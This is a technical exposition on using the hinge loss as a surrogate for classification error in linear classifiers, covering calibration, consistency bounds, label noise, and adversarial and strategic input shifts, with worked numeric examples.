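# The hinge loss as a stand-in for classification error under adversarial and strategic shift

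## Zero-one error, the hinge loss and two kinds of shift

Binary classification sorts cases into two groups using measurements of each case. For example, a bank decides which loan applications to grant, and a mail filter separates spam from other messages. In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to past cases labeled with their correct groups, then applies the rule to new cases. A linear classifier, one of the simplest such rules, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a group by the sign of the total.

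A case has an input x, a list of numbers called features, and a label y, the correct answer, which is +1 or -1. The classifier has a list of weights w and a constant b. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching feature, and its decision is the sign of the score. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) uses the convention that a score of exactly zero counts as positive. The inputs that score zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The margin, y f(x), is positive when the score is on the correct side of zero and negative when it is on the wrong side.

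The zero-one error of a classifier is the probability that the sign of its score differs from the label, for a case drawn at random from the population of interest. The name comes from the underlying loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. On a set of training cases, it is the fraction the classifier gets wrong.

### Why training uses a different loss

Zero-one error is the natural measure of a classifier, but it is poorly suited to optimisation. A tiny change in the weights changes no decisions unless some training point lies right at the boundary, so the number of mistakes usually stays the same. As a function of the weights, the training error is therefore flat except for sudden jumps. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, and where the error is flat there is no such direction. As He and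 Little (2023) state in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, the gradients are zero everywhere they exist.

If some linear classifier gets every training case right, an algorithm can find one efficiently. If none does, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Finding a decent approximation is also NP-hard in the worst case. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) considered data sets on which a conjunction of yes-or-no conditions gets all but a small fraction ε of the cases right. Every such conjunction is also a linear classifier, so a nearly perfect linear classifier exists. They proved that it is still NP-hard to find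 a linear classifier that gets even a fraction 1/2 + ε right, however small the constant ε, though random guessing would get about half right.

These are worst-case results, and particular data sets can be manageable. He and Little give an algorithm that always finds the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes, and they put its worst-case running time at 1.2 seconds for 150 points with three features. But the number of steps grows like N^(D+1) for N points with D features, which is more than 10^45 for 150 points with twenty features.

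So practitioners minimise a surrogate loss in place of the zero-one loss. Zhang's lecture notes, *Convex Relexation of ERM*, define a convex surrogate as a convex function of the margin that never increases as the margin grows, equals 1 at margin zero, and never lies below the zero-one loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This is useful in practice because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one.

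The hinge loss is the best-known example, and support vector machines minimise it, usually along with a penalty on the size of the weights. Its formula is

max{0, 1 - y f(x)}.

The hinge loss is 0 for any case with a margin of 1 or more. Below 1 it rises linearly, to 0.5 at margin 0.5, 1 at margin 0 and 2 at margin -1. A correct decision therefore still incurs a loss if the score is only narrowly on the right side, and the loss for a wrong decision grows without limit as the score moves further to the wrong side. The zero-one loss is 0 for every correct decision and 1 for every wrong one, whatever the size of the margin. Because a linear score is linear in w and b, the average hinge loss over a training set is convex in the weights, and an ordinary optimiser can minimise it.

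### How far a move can change the score

All of this assumes that the classifier receives each input unaltered, but often somebody can change the input first. The change must be limited, since otherwise any input could become any other. The usual limit is a budget r, the greatest distance the input can move, measured in a stated norm. The Euclidean norm is straight-line length. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single feature, so a budget of r in that norm lets every feature change by up to r at once.

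The effect of a move on a linear score is easy to compute. Moving x by δ changes the score from w·x + b to w·x + w·δ + b, a difference of w·δ, whatever the starting point. The largest difference that a move of length 1 can produce is the dual norm of the weights,

‖w‖* = max{w·v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1}.

Any move within the budget is r times some v of length at most 1, so it raises the score by at most r‖w‖*. Reversing the direction of the move shows that it lowers the score by at most the same amount. The bound is also tight: take the v that attains the maximum and stretch it to length r. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same two steps for a different problem, an inequality due to Hölder for the upper bound and then a move that spends the whole budget to attain it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown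 Costs*, prove the corresponding statement for people who alter their own features. The quantity

k = r‖w‖*

is the shift, the most that a budget of r can change the score.

The shift is r times the dual norm of w, so its size depends on the norm used for the budget. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. For a budget in the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and for a budget on the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute weight. With w = (3, 4) and r = 0.2, the three dual norms are 5, 7 and 4, and the shifts are 1, 1.4 and 0.8.

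With many features, the differences become large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that under a maximum-norm budget, the effect of each coordinate is small but their total can exceed the margin. If there are 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, changing every feature by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the score by 1. A Euclidean budget of 0.01 can move it by at most 0.01.

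The shortest move from x to a point where the score is zero has length |f(x)|/‖w‖*. Doubling w and b doubles every score and k, so the boundary and all distances to it stay the same, but the hinge loss changes.

### The adversary and the applicant

A budget determines which changes to an input are possible, but which of them happen depends on who is changing the input and what they want.

An adversary who knows the classifier, the input and the label moves the input to a point within the budget where the classifier is wrong, if there is one. Bao and colleagues count the adversary as successful if some permitted move brings the margin y f(x) to zero or below. A score of exactly zero therefore counts as an error for either label, which is slightly stricter than the sign convention above. For a linear classifier, the worst move lowers the margin by exactly k, so the adversary succeeds when the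 original margin is k or less. Bao and colleagues state this for weights of Euclidean length 1, where k equals r. The adversarial error is the probability that the adversary succeeds. It is never lower than the ordinary zero-one error, because the adversary can leave an input alone when the classifier already has it wrong. Minimising the adversarial error directly is also NP-hard for most classes of classifier, as Awasthi and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*.

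A loan applicant wants to be approved, whether or not they can repay and whether or not approval is the correct decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other then alters an input, at a cost, to obtain a better outcome. Someone who already has a positive decision leaves their input unchanged. Someone with a negative decision looks for the lowest-cost change that would make it positive, and makes that change only if the cost is less than the improvement is worth. The standard model assumes that people know the classifier exactly. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) starts from the same response but allows people to be unsure which classifier they will face.

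This cost comparison determines the budget r. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's version, the cost is a non-decreasing function of the distance moved, and r is the greatest distance whose cost does not exceed the value of a yes. If the cost is the squared distance and a yes is worth 0.04, then r = 0.2. Like Hardt and colleagues, they assume that a person who would exactly break even by moving does not move, which matters only for people at distance exactly r from the boundary.

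For a linear classifier, an applicant with a score of zero or more does nothing. An applicant with a score below zero but above -k moves just far enough to be accepted. One with a score below -k would have to move farther than acceptance is worth, so does not move. The strategic error is the zero-one error after these responses, measured against the original label. Hardt and colleagues use school admissions to illustrate why the label does not change. The number of books at home predicts a pupil's success, but parents who fill an attic with unread books do not make their child a better pupil.

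Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, write the strategic and adversarial responses as nearly the same formula. In both, the one who moves maximises a reward minus a cost of moving. The strategic person gets the reward when the decision is positive, and the adversary gets it when the decision differs from the label y, so only the adversary needs to know y.

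The loan example has a real counterpart. Some lenders in developing countries set credit limits from the way a person uses a mobile phone, and Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* in the 2026 version), report that manipulation became commonplace as borrowers learned which behaviours raise their limits. They built an app that imitated such a lender and ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, paying participants to use their phones like a high earner, for example. Revealing the decision rule cut the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average. Participants also found outgoing calls and messages easier to manipulate than incoming ones, so a realistic norm would give features unequal weight. The experiment is good evidence that people change their inputs, but weaker evidence for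 the all-or-nothing response above, because Björkegren and colleagues fitted a model in which people push up a graded decision at a cost that rises with the square of the change.

A small example shows how much the two responses can differ. Let w = (3, 4) and b = 0, with Euclidean distance and r = 0.2, so that k = 1. The population has two equally likely points: (0.1, 0.05), with label +1 and score 0.5, and (-0.1, -0.05), with label -1 and score -0.5. The classifier labels both correctly.

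| Input | Label | Original score | Score after the adversary's worst move | Score after a strategic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.05) | +1 | 0.5 | -0.5 (wrong) | 0.5, no move (right) |
| (-0.1, -0.05) | -1 | -0.5 | 0.5 (wrong) | 0, accepted (wrong) |

The adversary pushes the first point straight across the boundary to (-0.02, -0.11) and the second to (0.02, 0.11). The strategic person at the first point already gets a positive decision, so does not move. The person at the second point is 0.1 from the boundary, which is half the budget, and moves to (-0.04, 0.03), where the score is zero and the decision is positive. The zero-one error is 0, the adversarial error is 1 and the strategic error is 1/2.

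A strategic applicant can also correct a classifier's mistake by moving, which an adversary would never do. If the second point had label +1, the original decision would be wrong and the applicant's move would make it right.

### Three things a small loss might guarantee

Suppose training has produced a classifier with a small average surrogate loss. One might hope to draw any of three conclusions about its true error, and people often confuse them.

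The first is an upper bound on the error, which can be no larger than the expected surrogate loss. When inputs do not shift, the hinge loss satisfies this bound because it is at least 1 wherever the decision is wrong and never negative. An expected hinge loss of 0.3 therefore means the error is at most 30%. The bound does not determine whether another classifier would have an error of only 1%.

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for any sequence of classifiers whose expected surrogate loss approaches its lowest attainable value, the zero-one error also approaches its lowest attainable value. Calibration is the corresponding property at a single input. In the classical definition, both minima are taken over practically all functions, not just linear ones. If the positive cases lie inside a circle and the negative cases surround it, no sequence of linear classifiers comes near either minimum,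 so classical consistency guarantees nothing about their zero-one error.

The third guarantee is closeness to the best classifier in a given class, such as the best linear one. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, splits a classifier's excess error into the gap between it and the best in its class, and the gap between the best in the class and the best possible. Training within the class can shrink only the first gap. Zhong therefore looks for bounds on that gap in terms of the corresponding gap for the surrogate that hold for an actual classifier and not only in the limit. Even the best classifier in the class can have a high error if every classifier in the class does badly on the data.

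Each question also arises for adversarial error and for strategic error, and an answer for unshifted inputs may not hold for either. The upper bound is the easiest of the three to obtain, but it fails even in the running example. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) changes the scores to 1 and -1, so the hinge loss is zero at both points. The shift also doubles, to 2, and the boundary stays the same, so the adversary still makes both decisions wrong and the applicant at the second point still gets the loan.

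## What minimising the hinge loss guarantees when the data do not move

If nobody moves the inputs, the expected hinge loss over the population, or hinge risk, is never less than the zero-one error, but it can be much larger. Suppose 30% of cases are positive whatever the input, and a classifier always scores -1. Every negative case has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0, while every positive case has a margin of -1 and a loss of 2. The hinge risk is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, twice the zero-one error of 0.3.

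Better training would not close this gap, because no classifier has a lower hinge risk or a lower error on this population. A poorly trained classifier can have a wider gap. For example, one that always scores -0.1 makes the same decisions with a hinge risk of 0.96. One that always scores -10 also makes the same decisions, but its hinge risk is 3.3, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. The bound is most informative when the hinge risk is close to zero, which can happen only if the features nearly determine the label.

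### Calibration and the excess-risk theorem

Whether a small hinge risk leads to the lowest possible error is a separate matter, and it comes down to what happens at a single input. Write η(x) for the probability that a case with input x is positive, and suppose the classifier gives that input the score α. The conditional hinge risk is the expected loss at that input:

η max{0, 1 - α} + (1 - η) max{0, 1 + α}.

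For scores between -1 and 1 this equals 1 - (2η - 1)α, a straight line in α. When η is above 1/2 the line slopes downwards, so the best score in this range is 1. Raising the score past 1 saves nothing more on the positive cases and costs more on the negative ones. When η is below 1/2, the same argument in reverse gives -1. The minimiser is therefore

sign(2η(x) - 1),

and the lowest conditional hinge risk is 1 - |2η - 1|, which is twice the smaller of η and 1 - η. At η = 1/2 exactly, all scores from -1 to 1 tie.

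The Bayes classifier chooses the likelier label at every input, which gives the lowest possible error. The hinge minimiser makes the same decisions, but its score carries no other information about η, since it is 1 whether a positive label is 51% or 99% likely.

Calibration requires every score on the wrong side of zero to have a conditional risk strictly above the minimum, by a margin that does not vanish as the score approaches zero. For the hinge loss, the risk of a wrong-side score is lowest near zero, where it approaches 1. The minimum is 1 - |2η - 1|, so a wrong decision adds at least |2η - 1| to the risk. This is positive unless η = 1/2, when neither decision is wrong. The lecture notes that Xinhai Zhang and Wenshu Dai wrote up give a test that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006: a convex loss is calibrated exactly when, as a function of the margin, it is differentiable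 at zero with a negative derivative. The hinge loss meets this condition because its slope at zero is -1 and its kink is at margin 1. The loss max{0, -y f(x)} has its kink at zero and is not calibrated, because a score of 0 has zero conditional risk for every η.

From here the main theorem takes only a few lines. At an input where the classifier picks the likelier label, its excess error is zero and its excess hinge risk is at least zero. Where it picks the less likely label, its excess error is the difference between the two label probabilities, |2η - 1|. Its excess hinge risk is at least |2η - 1| as well. Averaging over all inputs gives

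error(f) - lowest error ≤ hinge risk(f) - lowest hinge risk.

Both minima are over all measurable functions, so one can choose the best score at each input separately. For a single input with η = 0.8 and a score of -0.5, the excess error is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 and the excess hinge risk is 1.3 - 0.4 = 0.9. *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) traces results of this kind to Tong Zhang in 2004, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe in 2006, and Steinwart in 2007.

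The theorem implies consistency, because the excess error must shrink to zero whenever the excess hinge risk does. It also gives a tighter upper bound on the error. The lowest hinge risk is twice the lowest error, so, as Zhong points out, rearranging the inequality shows that the error is at most the hinge risk minus the lowest error. In the population with 30% positives, this bound is 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3, which equals the actual error. The lowest error is seldom known, but any lower bound on it can be subtracted instead. For example, if no classifier using these features can have an error below 5%, we can subtract 0.05 from the hinge risk.

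Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's theorem covers every calibrated convex loss, but how tightly the excess loss bounds the excess error depends on the loss. With the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss. With the exponential loss, exp(-y f(x)), an excess error of u guarantees only an excess loss of at least 1 - √(1 - u²), which is about u²/2 when u is small. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore limits the excess error to 0.01 with the hinge loss but to about 0.14 with the exponential loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) credits the general pattern to Frongillo and Waggoner (2021). Consistent piecewise-linear losses have a linear rate, while Lipschitz convex losses that are strictly convex in some region can do no better than a square-root rate.

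The Massart noise condition assumes that η(x) stays at least some fixed distance β from 1/2 at every input. Under this condition, Zhong derives a linear bound for the curved losses (exponential, logistic and quadratic) too, once the excess loss is small enough. With β = 0.4, the excess error is at most twice the excess exponential loss when that excess loss is at most 0.4.

These guarantees are useful only if training can bring the hinge risk near its minimum over all functions. Kernel methods, which build a score out of similarities to the training cases, can do so with enough data. Fiedler (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, proves consistency for support vector machines with the hinge loss when each input is a probability distribution that the learner sees only through samples, such as repeated measurements of a patient's biomarkers. Consistency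 alone does not guarantee any speed of convergence. Fiedler notes that such a guarantee needs assumptions about the population, and the ones natural to classification concern noise and margins.

### Why the theorem does not cover linear classifiers

The excess-risk inequality still holds when f is linear, because linear functions are measurable. Its right-hand side is the gap between f's hinge risk and the lowest hinge risk any measurable function can reach. The function that reaches this minimum jumps from -1 to 1 wherever η(x) crosses 1/2, and a linear function cannot jump. When the best linear classifier has a hinge risk well above the overall minimum, the inequality allows a large excess classification error, and such an error can occur.

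Take one feature and classifiers of the form f(x) = wx, with no constant. Put 90% of the population at x = 0.1 with label +1 and 10% at x = 1 with label -1. Any positive w gets the first group right and the second wrong, for an error of 10%. Any negative w does the opposite, for an error of 90%. The hinge risk is

0.9 max{0, 1 - 0.1w} + 0.1 max{0, 1 + w},

which equals 1 + 0.01w for w between -1 and 10. It falls as w falls, down to 0.99 at w = -1, and rises again beyond that. So the hinge minimiser is w = -1, and it is wrong about 90% of the population.

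The small group determines the sign of w because it is ten times farther from the origin. Raising w by 1 raises the large group's score by 0.1, which lowers the hinge risk by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The same change raises the small group's score by 1, which increases the risk by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. These two effects are nearly equal, so moving the large group from 0.1 to 0.12 is enough to change the sign. The hinge minimiser becomes w = 8.33, and its error drops to 10%. More training data would not help in the original case, since w = -1 minimises the population hinge risk.

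One could object that the example is rigged by leaving out the constant b. With it, the line through a score of 1 at x = 0.1 and a score of -1 at x = 1 separates the groups perfectly and has zero hinge risk. But a symmetric version with four points survives the objection. It comes from Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, here with specific numbers:

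| Input | Label | Share of population | Score under the hinge minimiser, f(x) = -x |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | +1 | 5% | 1 (right) |
| -0.1 | -1 | 45% | 0.1 (wrong) |
| 0.1 | +1 | 45% | -0.1 (wrong) |
| 1 | -1 | 5% | -1 (right) |

Reversing the signs of both the inputs and the labels leaves the population unchanged, so a nonzero constant b only adds to the hinge risk. The minimiser is again w = -1, with b = 0, a hinge risk of 0.99 and an error of 90%. The best linear classifier predicts positive to the right of zero and negative to the left, and has an error of 10%. By shrinking both the share of outlying points and the distance of the inner points from zero, Ben-David and colleagues show that for any convex loss the minimiser's error can be arbitrarily close to 1, even when some linear classifier has an arbitrarily small error.

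An unrestricted function can give each of these points the score it needs, so the lowest hinge risk and the lowest error over all functions are both zero here. The excess-risk theorem then gives 0.9 ≤ 0.99, which is correct but not useful. Calibration is also an unreliable way to rank losses for a restricted class. *Beyond Tsybakov* cites work by Long and Servedio (2013) and by Zhang and Agarwal (2020) in which a loss that is consistent over all functions fails on a restricted class while an inconsistent one succeeds.

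### A guarantee from margins

Minimising the hinge loss fails in the example because the good classifiers make a few mistakes with very large hinge loss. Ben-David and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that some linear classifier has a small margin error, which is the probability that y f(x) is less than 1. A correct decision therefore counts as a margin error if its score is only narrowly on the right side.

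Suppose some predictor in the class has scores between -B and B and a margin error of ν. Its hinge loss is zero whenever the margin is at least 1, and never more than B + 1 otherwise, so its hinge risk is at most (B + 1)ν. The hinge minimiser has a hinge risk no higher than that, and an error no higher than its own hinge risk. Its error is therefore at most

(B + 1)ν.

The argument doesn't rely on linearity, so it works for any class of predictors. If the inputs have length at most 1 and b = 0, B is the length of the weights, and a score of 1 corresponds to a distance of 1/B from the boundary. A large B means the predictor needs large weights to get its margins.

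In the two-point example, the positive weight that gives the large group a margin of 1 is w = 10. This gives B = 10, ν = 0.1 and a bound of 1.1, which rules out nothing. If the group at x = 1 makes up 1% of the population, the bound is 0.11. The hinge minimiser is then w = 10, with a hinge risk of exactly 0.11 and an error of 1%.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that no other convex loss can do much better. For every convex loss there are populations on which the minimiser's error is at least the smaller of (B + 1)ν/2 and 1/2, up to an arbitrarily small amount. In their construction, the minimiser misclassifies a whole group of cases. In an example of this kind, 2% of the population is at x = -1 with label +1, 10% is at -0.1 with label -1, and 88% is at 0.1 with label +1. A boundary at zero errs only on the 2%, and with w = 10 it has a margin error of 2% and a hinge risk of 0.22. The minimiser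 is the constant score f(x) = 1, which has a hinge risk of 0.20. It accepts everyone and errs on the 10%, while the upper bound on the error for this population is 22%.

So in the worst case, the hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best convex loss. For large B, the guarantee for the logistic loss also grows roughly in proportion to B, but the guarantee for the squared hinge loss grows at least as fast as B², and the guarantee for the exponential loss grows exponentially. With B = 10 and ν = 0.001, the hinge minimiser misclassifies at most 1.1% of cases, while Ben-David and colleagues' lower bound for the exponential loss is 12.5%. These figures compare worst cases, and the ranking may well be different on an ordinary data set.

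For n training cases, Ben-David and colleagues bound the expected error by about 2(B + 1)ν plus a term of order B²/n, which accounts for the finite sample. They also note that the factor-of-two barrier can be avoided with a randomised algorithm from Long and Servedio (2011). This algorithm improves on the convex losses by a factor that grows with log B, but the predictor it returns need not be linear.

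### Bounds for a particular class

The margin bound limits the error itself. It does not compare the error with that of the best classifier in the class, and this comparison is what an H-consistency bound is for. H stands for the class of classifiers that training may choose from. In the simplest form, the bound states that for every f in H,

error(f) - best error in H ≤ Γ(hinge risk(f) - best hinge risk in H),

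where Γ is some function that never decreases. If Γ(0) = 0, minimising the hinge risk within H would minimise the error within H. The four-point example shows that no such bound can hold for linear classifiers on all populations, since there the right side is Γ(0) and the left side is 0.8.

Zhong's general theorems therefore include a correction for each loss, the minimizability gap. To compute it, first find the lowest risk that a single member of H achieves over the whole population. Then pretend that one may pick a different member of H for each input, always the best one for that input, and average the resulting risks. The gap is the first number minus the second. It is the price of having to use one classifier everywhere. With M₀₁ for the gap of the zero-one loss and M for that of the hinge loss, the corrected bound is

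error(f) - best error in H + M₀₁ ≤ Γ(hinge risk(f) - best hinge risk in H + M).

When the hypothesis class is all measurable functions, both gaps are zero, and the bound for the hinge loss becomes the ordinary excess-risk theorem. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) therefore treats H-consistency bounds as strictly stronger than classical consistency. Zhong proves bounds of the same form for adversarial error, using losses other than the hinge.

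For linear classifiers whose constant b may be as large as 1, Γ for the hinge loss leaves its argument unchanged. In the four-point example, the best linear hinge risk is 0.99. Choosing a separate linear classifier at each input would reduce the hinge risk to zero, so M = 0.99. The same reasoning gives M₀₁ = 0.1. For the hinge minimiser, the bound is 0.9 - 0.1 + 0.1 ≤ 0.99 - 0.99 + 0.99, which simplifies to the same unhelpful inequality as before, 0.9 ≤ 0.99.

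Zhong's bound matches the classical one whenever b can reach 1, because the two gaps then equal the distances between the best in the class and the best possible, and the best-in-class terms cancel. The bounds differ when the limit on b is below 1, but Zhong's then divides the right side by that limit, which makes it larger. With |w| at most 1 and |b| at most 0.5, Zhong's bound guarantees only that the error in the example is below 1.26.

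The bounds are more useful when the gaps are small. For a linear class, this means that one linear classifier is close to the best choice at nearly every input. A user cannot directly check whether this holds. Zhong describes the gap as an inherent property of the class and the population that one cannot hope to estimate or minimise.

### When some of the labels are wrong

In the counterexamples so far, someone chose the positions of the points. Researchers have studied adversarial label noise in the hope that convex losses do better when the inputs are spread out in some natural way. In this setting, an adversary leaves the inputs fixed but chooses a small fraction of the labels to flip, starting from data that some linear classifier through the origin classifies perfectly. Let opt be the lowest error of any linear classifier through the origin on the resulting data. The question is how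 close to opt the error can get when we train such a classifier by minimising a convex loss.

A refinement of the margin argument gives a first answer. The bound (B + 1)ν charges the full B + 1 for every margin error, but a correct decision with a small margin has a hinge loss of at most 1. Take inputs of length at most 1, and scale the best classifier's weights to length B. Its mistakes make up a fraction opt of the population and cost at most B + 1 each. Its correct decisions cost at most 1 each, and only those within a distance of 1/B from the boundary cost anything. If at most a fraction 2γ of the population lies within any distance γ of the boundary, the hinge risk is no more than

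(B + 1)opt + 2/B.

Choosing B = √(2/opt) makes this opt + 2√(2 opt), and the hinge minimiser's error is at most this value. For opt = 0.001 the bound is 9%. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) uses this decomposition to show that gradient descent on a convex surrogate reaches an error of order √opt, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers a broad family of input distributions, including all log-concave distributions (such as the Gaussian) with mean zero and identity covariance.

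An error of order √opt is far better than 90%, but for small opt it is still many times opt. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) prove in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Even for Gaussian inputs, there is a single pattern of flipped labels on which every convex loss that penalises smaller margins at least as much as larger ones, the hinge loss included, has a minimiser whose error is more than any constant multiple of opt as opt shrinks. How much more depends on how often inputs fall far from the origin:

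| Distribution of the inputs | Minimiser's error for any such convex loss, at least of order | Error with the non-convex loss, of order |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt √log(1/opt) | opt |
| Log-concave | opt log(1/opt) | opt |
| Heavy-tailed, with parameter s > 2 | opt^(1 - 1/s) | opt |

The Gaussian factor grows very slowly, but the heavy-tailed factor grows faster. With s = 3 and opt = 0.001, the heavy-tailed lower bound is of order 0.01, ten times opt.

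The mechanism is the same leverage as in the two-point example. Diakonikolas and colleagues flip labels only beyond some distance Z from the origin. They leave a wedge of distant points unflipped so that the flipped ones pull to one side. A convex loss that rises at all must keep rising at least linearly as a score moves further to the wrong side, so each flipped point pulls on the weights roughly in proportion to its distance. Near the best classifier, the pull of the flipped points outweighs that of the correct ones, so no minimiser can lie there. For Gaussian inputs in two dimensions, the fraction beyond Z is exp(-Z²/2). If opt is about that size, Z is about √(2 log(1/opt)), so the extra factor in the first row of the table is the distance of the flipped points.

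A loss that levels off should avoid this problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the convex loss with a sigmoid of the margin, a smooth version of the zero-one step that never exceeds 1, and keep the weight vector at length 1. Points far from the boundary then have almost no influence. Stochastic gradient descent on this loss reaches an error of order opt for all three families in the table, although the loss is not convex. If the sigmoid is too steep, most of the influence goes to points near the boundary, which may all be mislabelled. The right steepness depends on opt, so the algorithm searches over a range of values.

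That left a gap for convex losses between √opt and the lower bounds in the table. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, closed it for the logistic loss, though not for the hinge loss. For any opt up to 1/100, they constructed a bounded two-dimensional population that meets the usual regularity conditions but on which the logistic minimiser's error is at least √opt/(60π). The small constant makes the bound weak at realistic noise levels, so the result matters mainly for its √opt rate. That population's density has abrupt edges. If the density instead changes gradually with direction, they prove that minimising the logistic loss gives an error within a logarithmic factor of opt.

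Ji and colleagues also found a convex remedy that does not need the smoothness condition. It first minimises the logistic loss, then runs stochastic gradient descent on max{0, -y f(x)}, starting from the resulting weights and searching only a restricted region. They call this loss the hinge loss, although its kink is at zero rather than at one. It is the loss that fails the calibration test, and its minimum over all weights is the useless w = 0, so the starting point and the restricted region matter. The resulting error is of order opt log(1/opt), which matches the lower bound for log-concave inputs.

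Other researchers have kept the hinge loss but given suspicious training cases less weight. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) attributes this approach to a series of papers by Shen from 2021 to 2025, lists extensions to sparse and multiclass problems, and studies the barriers the approach faces. Much of that work addresses malicious noise, a harsher model in which the adversary may replace both the inputs and the labels of some training cases.

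## Adversarial shift: the hinge loss with the worst perturbation built in

An adversary can defeat a classifier whose ordinary hinge loss is zero, as in the running example with the weights (6, 8). The ordinary loss is computed at the original inputs, so it doesn't account for where the adversary could move them. An obvious fix is to use, for each case, the largest hinge loss that any permitted move could produce. For a linear classifier, this maximum has a simple formula.

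### The worst move

For a case (x, y) and a move δ of length at most r, the hinge loss after the move is max{0, 1 - y f(x + δ)}. We want its largest value over all such moves.

The hinge loss never increases as the margin grows, so a perturbation that minimizes the margin also maximizes the loss. To find the worst-case loss, it is enough to find the smallest margin.

A move within the budget can change the score by up to k = r‖w‖* in either direction, so the smallest margin is y f(x) - k, whichever label the case has. Putting it into the hinge loss gives

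max{0, 1 - y f(x) + k}.

This is the adversarial hinge loss. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives the worst perturbation for any norm as -y r v, where v is a vector of length 1 in that norm that maximizes w·v. With the Euclidean norm, the adversary moves the input at right angles to the boundary. With the maximum norm, it changes every feature with a nonzero weight by the full r. Because v does not depend on x, the same displacement is worst for every positive case, and its reverse is worst for every negative case.

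The argument uses only the fact that the hinge loss never increases with the margin. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the same argument for the logistic and exponential losses, and a lemma in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) covers any non-decreasing function of a linear score.

In the running example, with w = (3, 4) and a shift of 1, both points have an ordinary hinge loss of 0.5 and an adversarial hinge loss of 1 - 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The adversarial loss equals the ordinary hinge loss after the adversary's worst move, which leaves each point with a margin of -0.5.

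### An upper bound that is still convex

The adversary succeeds exactly when y f(x) is at most k. The adversarial hinge loss is then at least 1, because 1 - y f(x) + k is at least 1. When the adversary fails, the loss is still at least 0. The adversarial hinge loss is therefore at least as large as the adversarial zero-one loss on every example, and so on average. If its average over the population is 0.1, an adversary with this budget can make the classifier wrong on at most 10% of examples.

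In the running example the bound is 1.5, while the adversarial error is 1. Doubling the weights no longer hides the problem, because it raises the adversarial hinge loss from 1.5 to 2 as the ordinary loss falls to zero. If we multiply w and b by t, the loss becomes

max{0, 1 - t(y f(x) - k)}.

A larger t lowers the loss for cases out of the adversary's reach and raises it for cases within reach. The loss is zero only when the margin is at least 1 + k, which means the input is on the correct side of the boundary and at least r + 1/‖w‖* from it.

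The loss is also convex in (w, b). For any fixed move, the hinge loss at the moved input is convex in the weights, and the maximum of a family of convex functions is convex. Convexity also follows from the formula, because 1 - y f(x) is linear in w and b, and a norm multiplied by a positive number is convex. This argument requires k to be added for both labels. The strategic hinge loss subtracts k for positive cases, so it is not convex in general. Minimising the average adversarial hinge loss over a training set is a linear program with a maximum-norm budget and a second-order cone program with a Euclidean budget, both of which standard software can solve.

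A solver can therefore find the minimum, but the classifier that attains it may not have the lowest adversarial error. Bao and colleagues prove that no convex loss is calibrated for adversarial error over linear classifiers.

The lowest possible loss depends on how the budget compares with the spacing of the data. The two points in the running example are about 0.224 apart, so a line that separates them can be at most 0.112 from the nearer one. With r = 0.2, the lowest possible average adversarial hinge loss is 1, reached only at w = 0, which ignores the features. With r = 0.05, the weights (12, 16) bring it down to zero. For training data that a linear classifier can separate, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives a general rule, which it credits to Ben-Tal and colleagues. The linear classifier that withstands the largest budget is the one farthest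 from its nearest training point. Up to scaling, it is also the one with the smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1.

### A budget for each case or for the average

So far the perturbation of each case has had a separate limit, and the adversary cannot perturb one case less in order to perturb another more. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) also lets the limit vary between training cases, which makes sense when some measurements are noisier than others. The derivation is the same, with each case's limit in place of r.

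A different kind of adversary has a limit on the average distance moved. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that cases have to travel to turn one population into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every population within distance ρ of the original. Suppose that only features can move, and that they can go anywhere. The largest average hinge loss in the ball is then

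average of max{0, 1 - y f(x)} + ρ‖w‖*.

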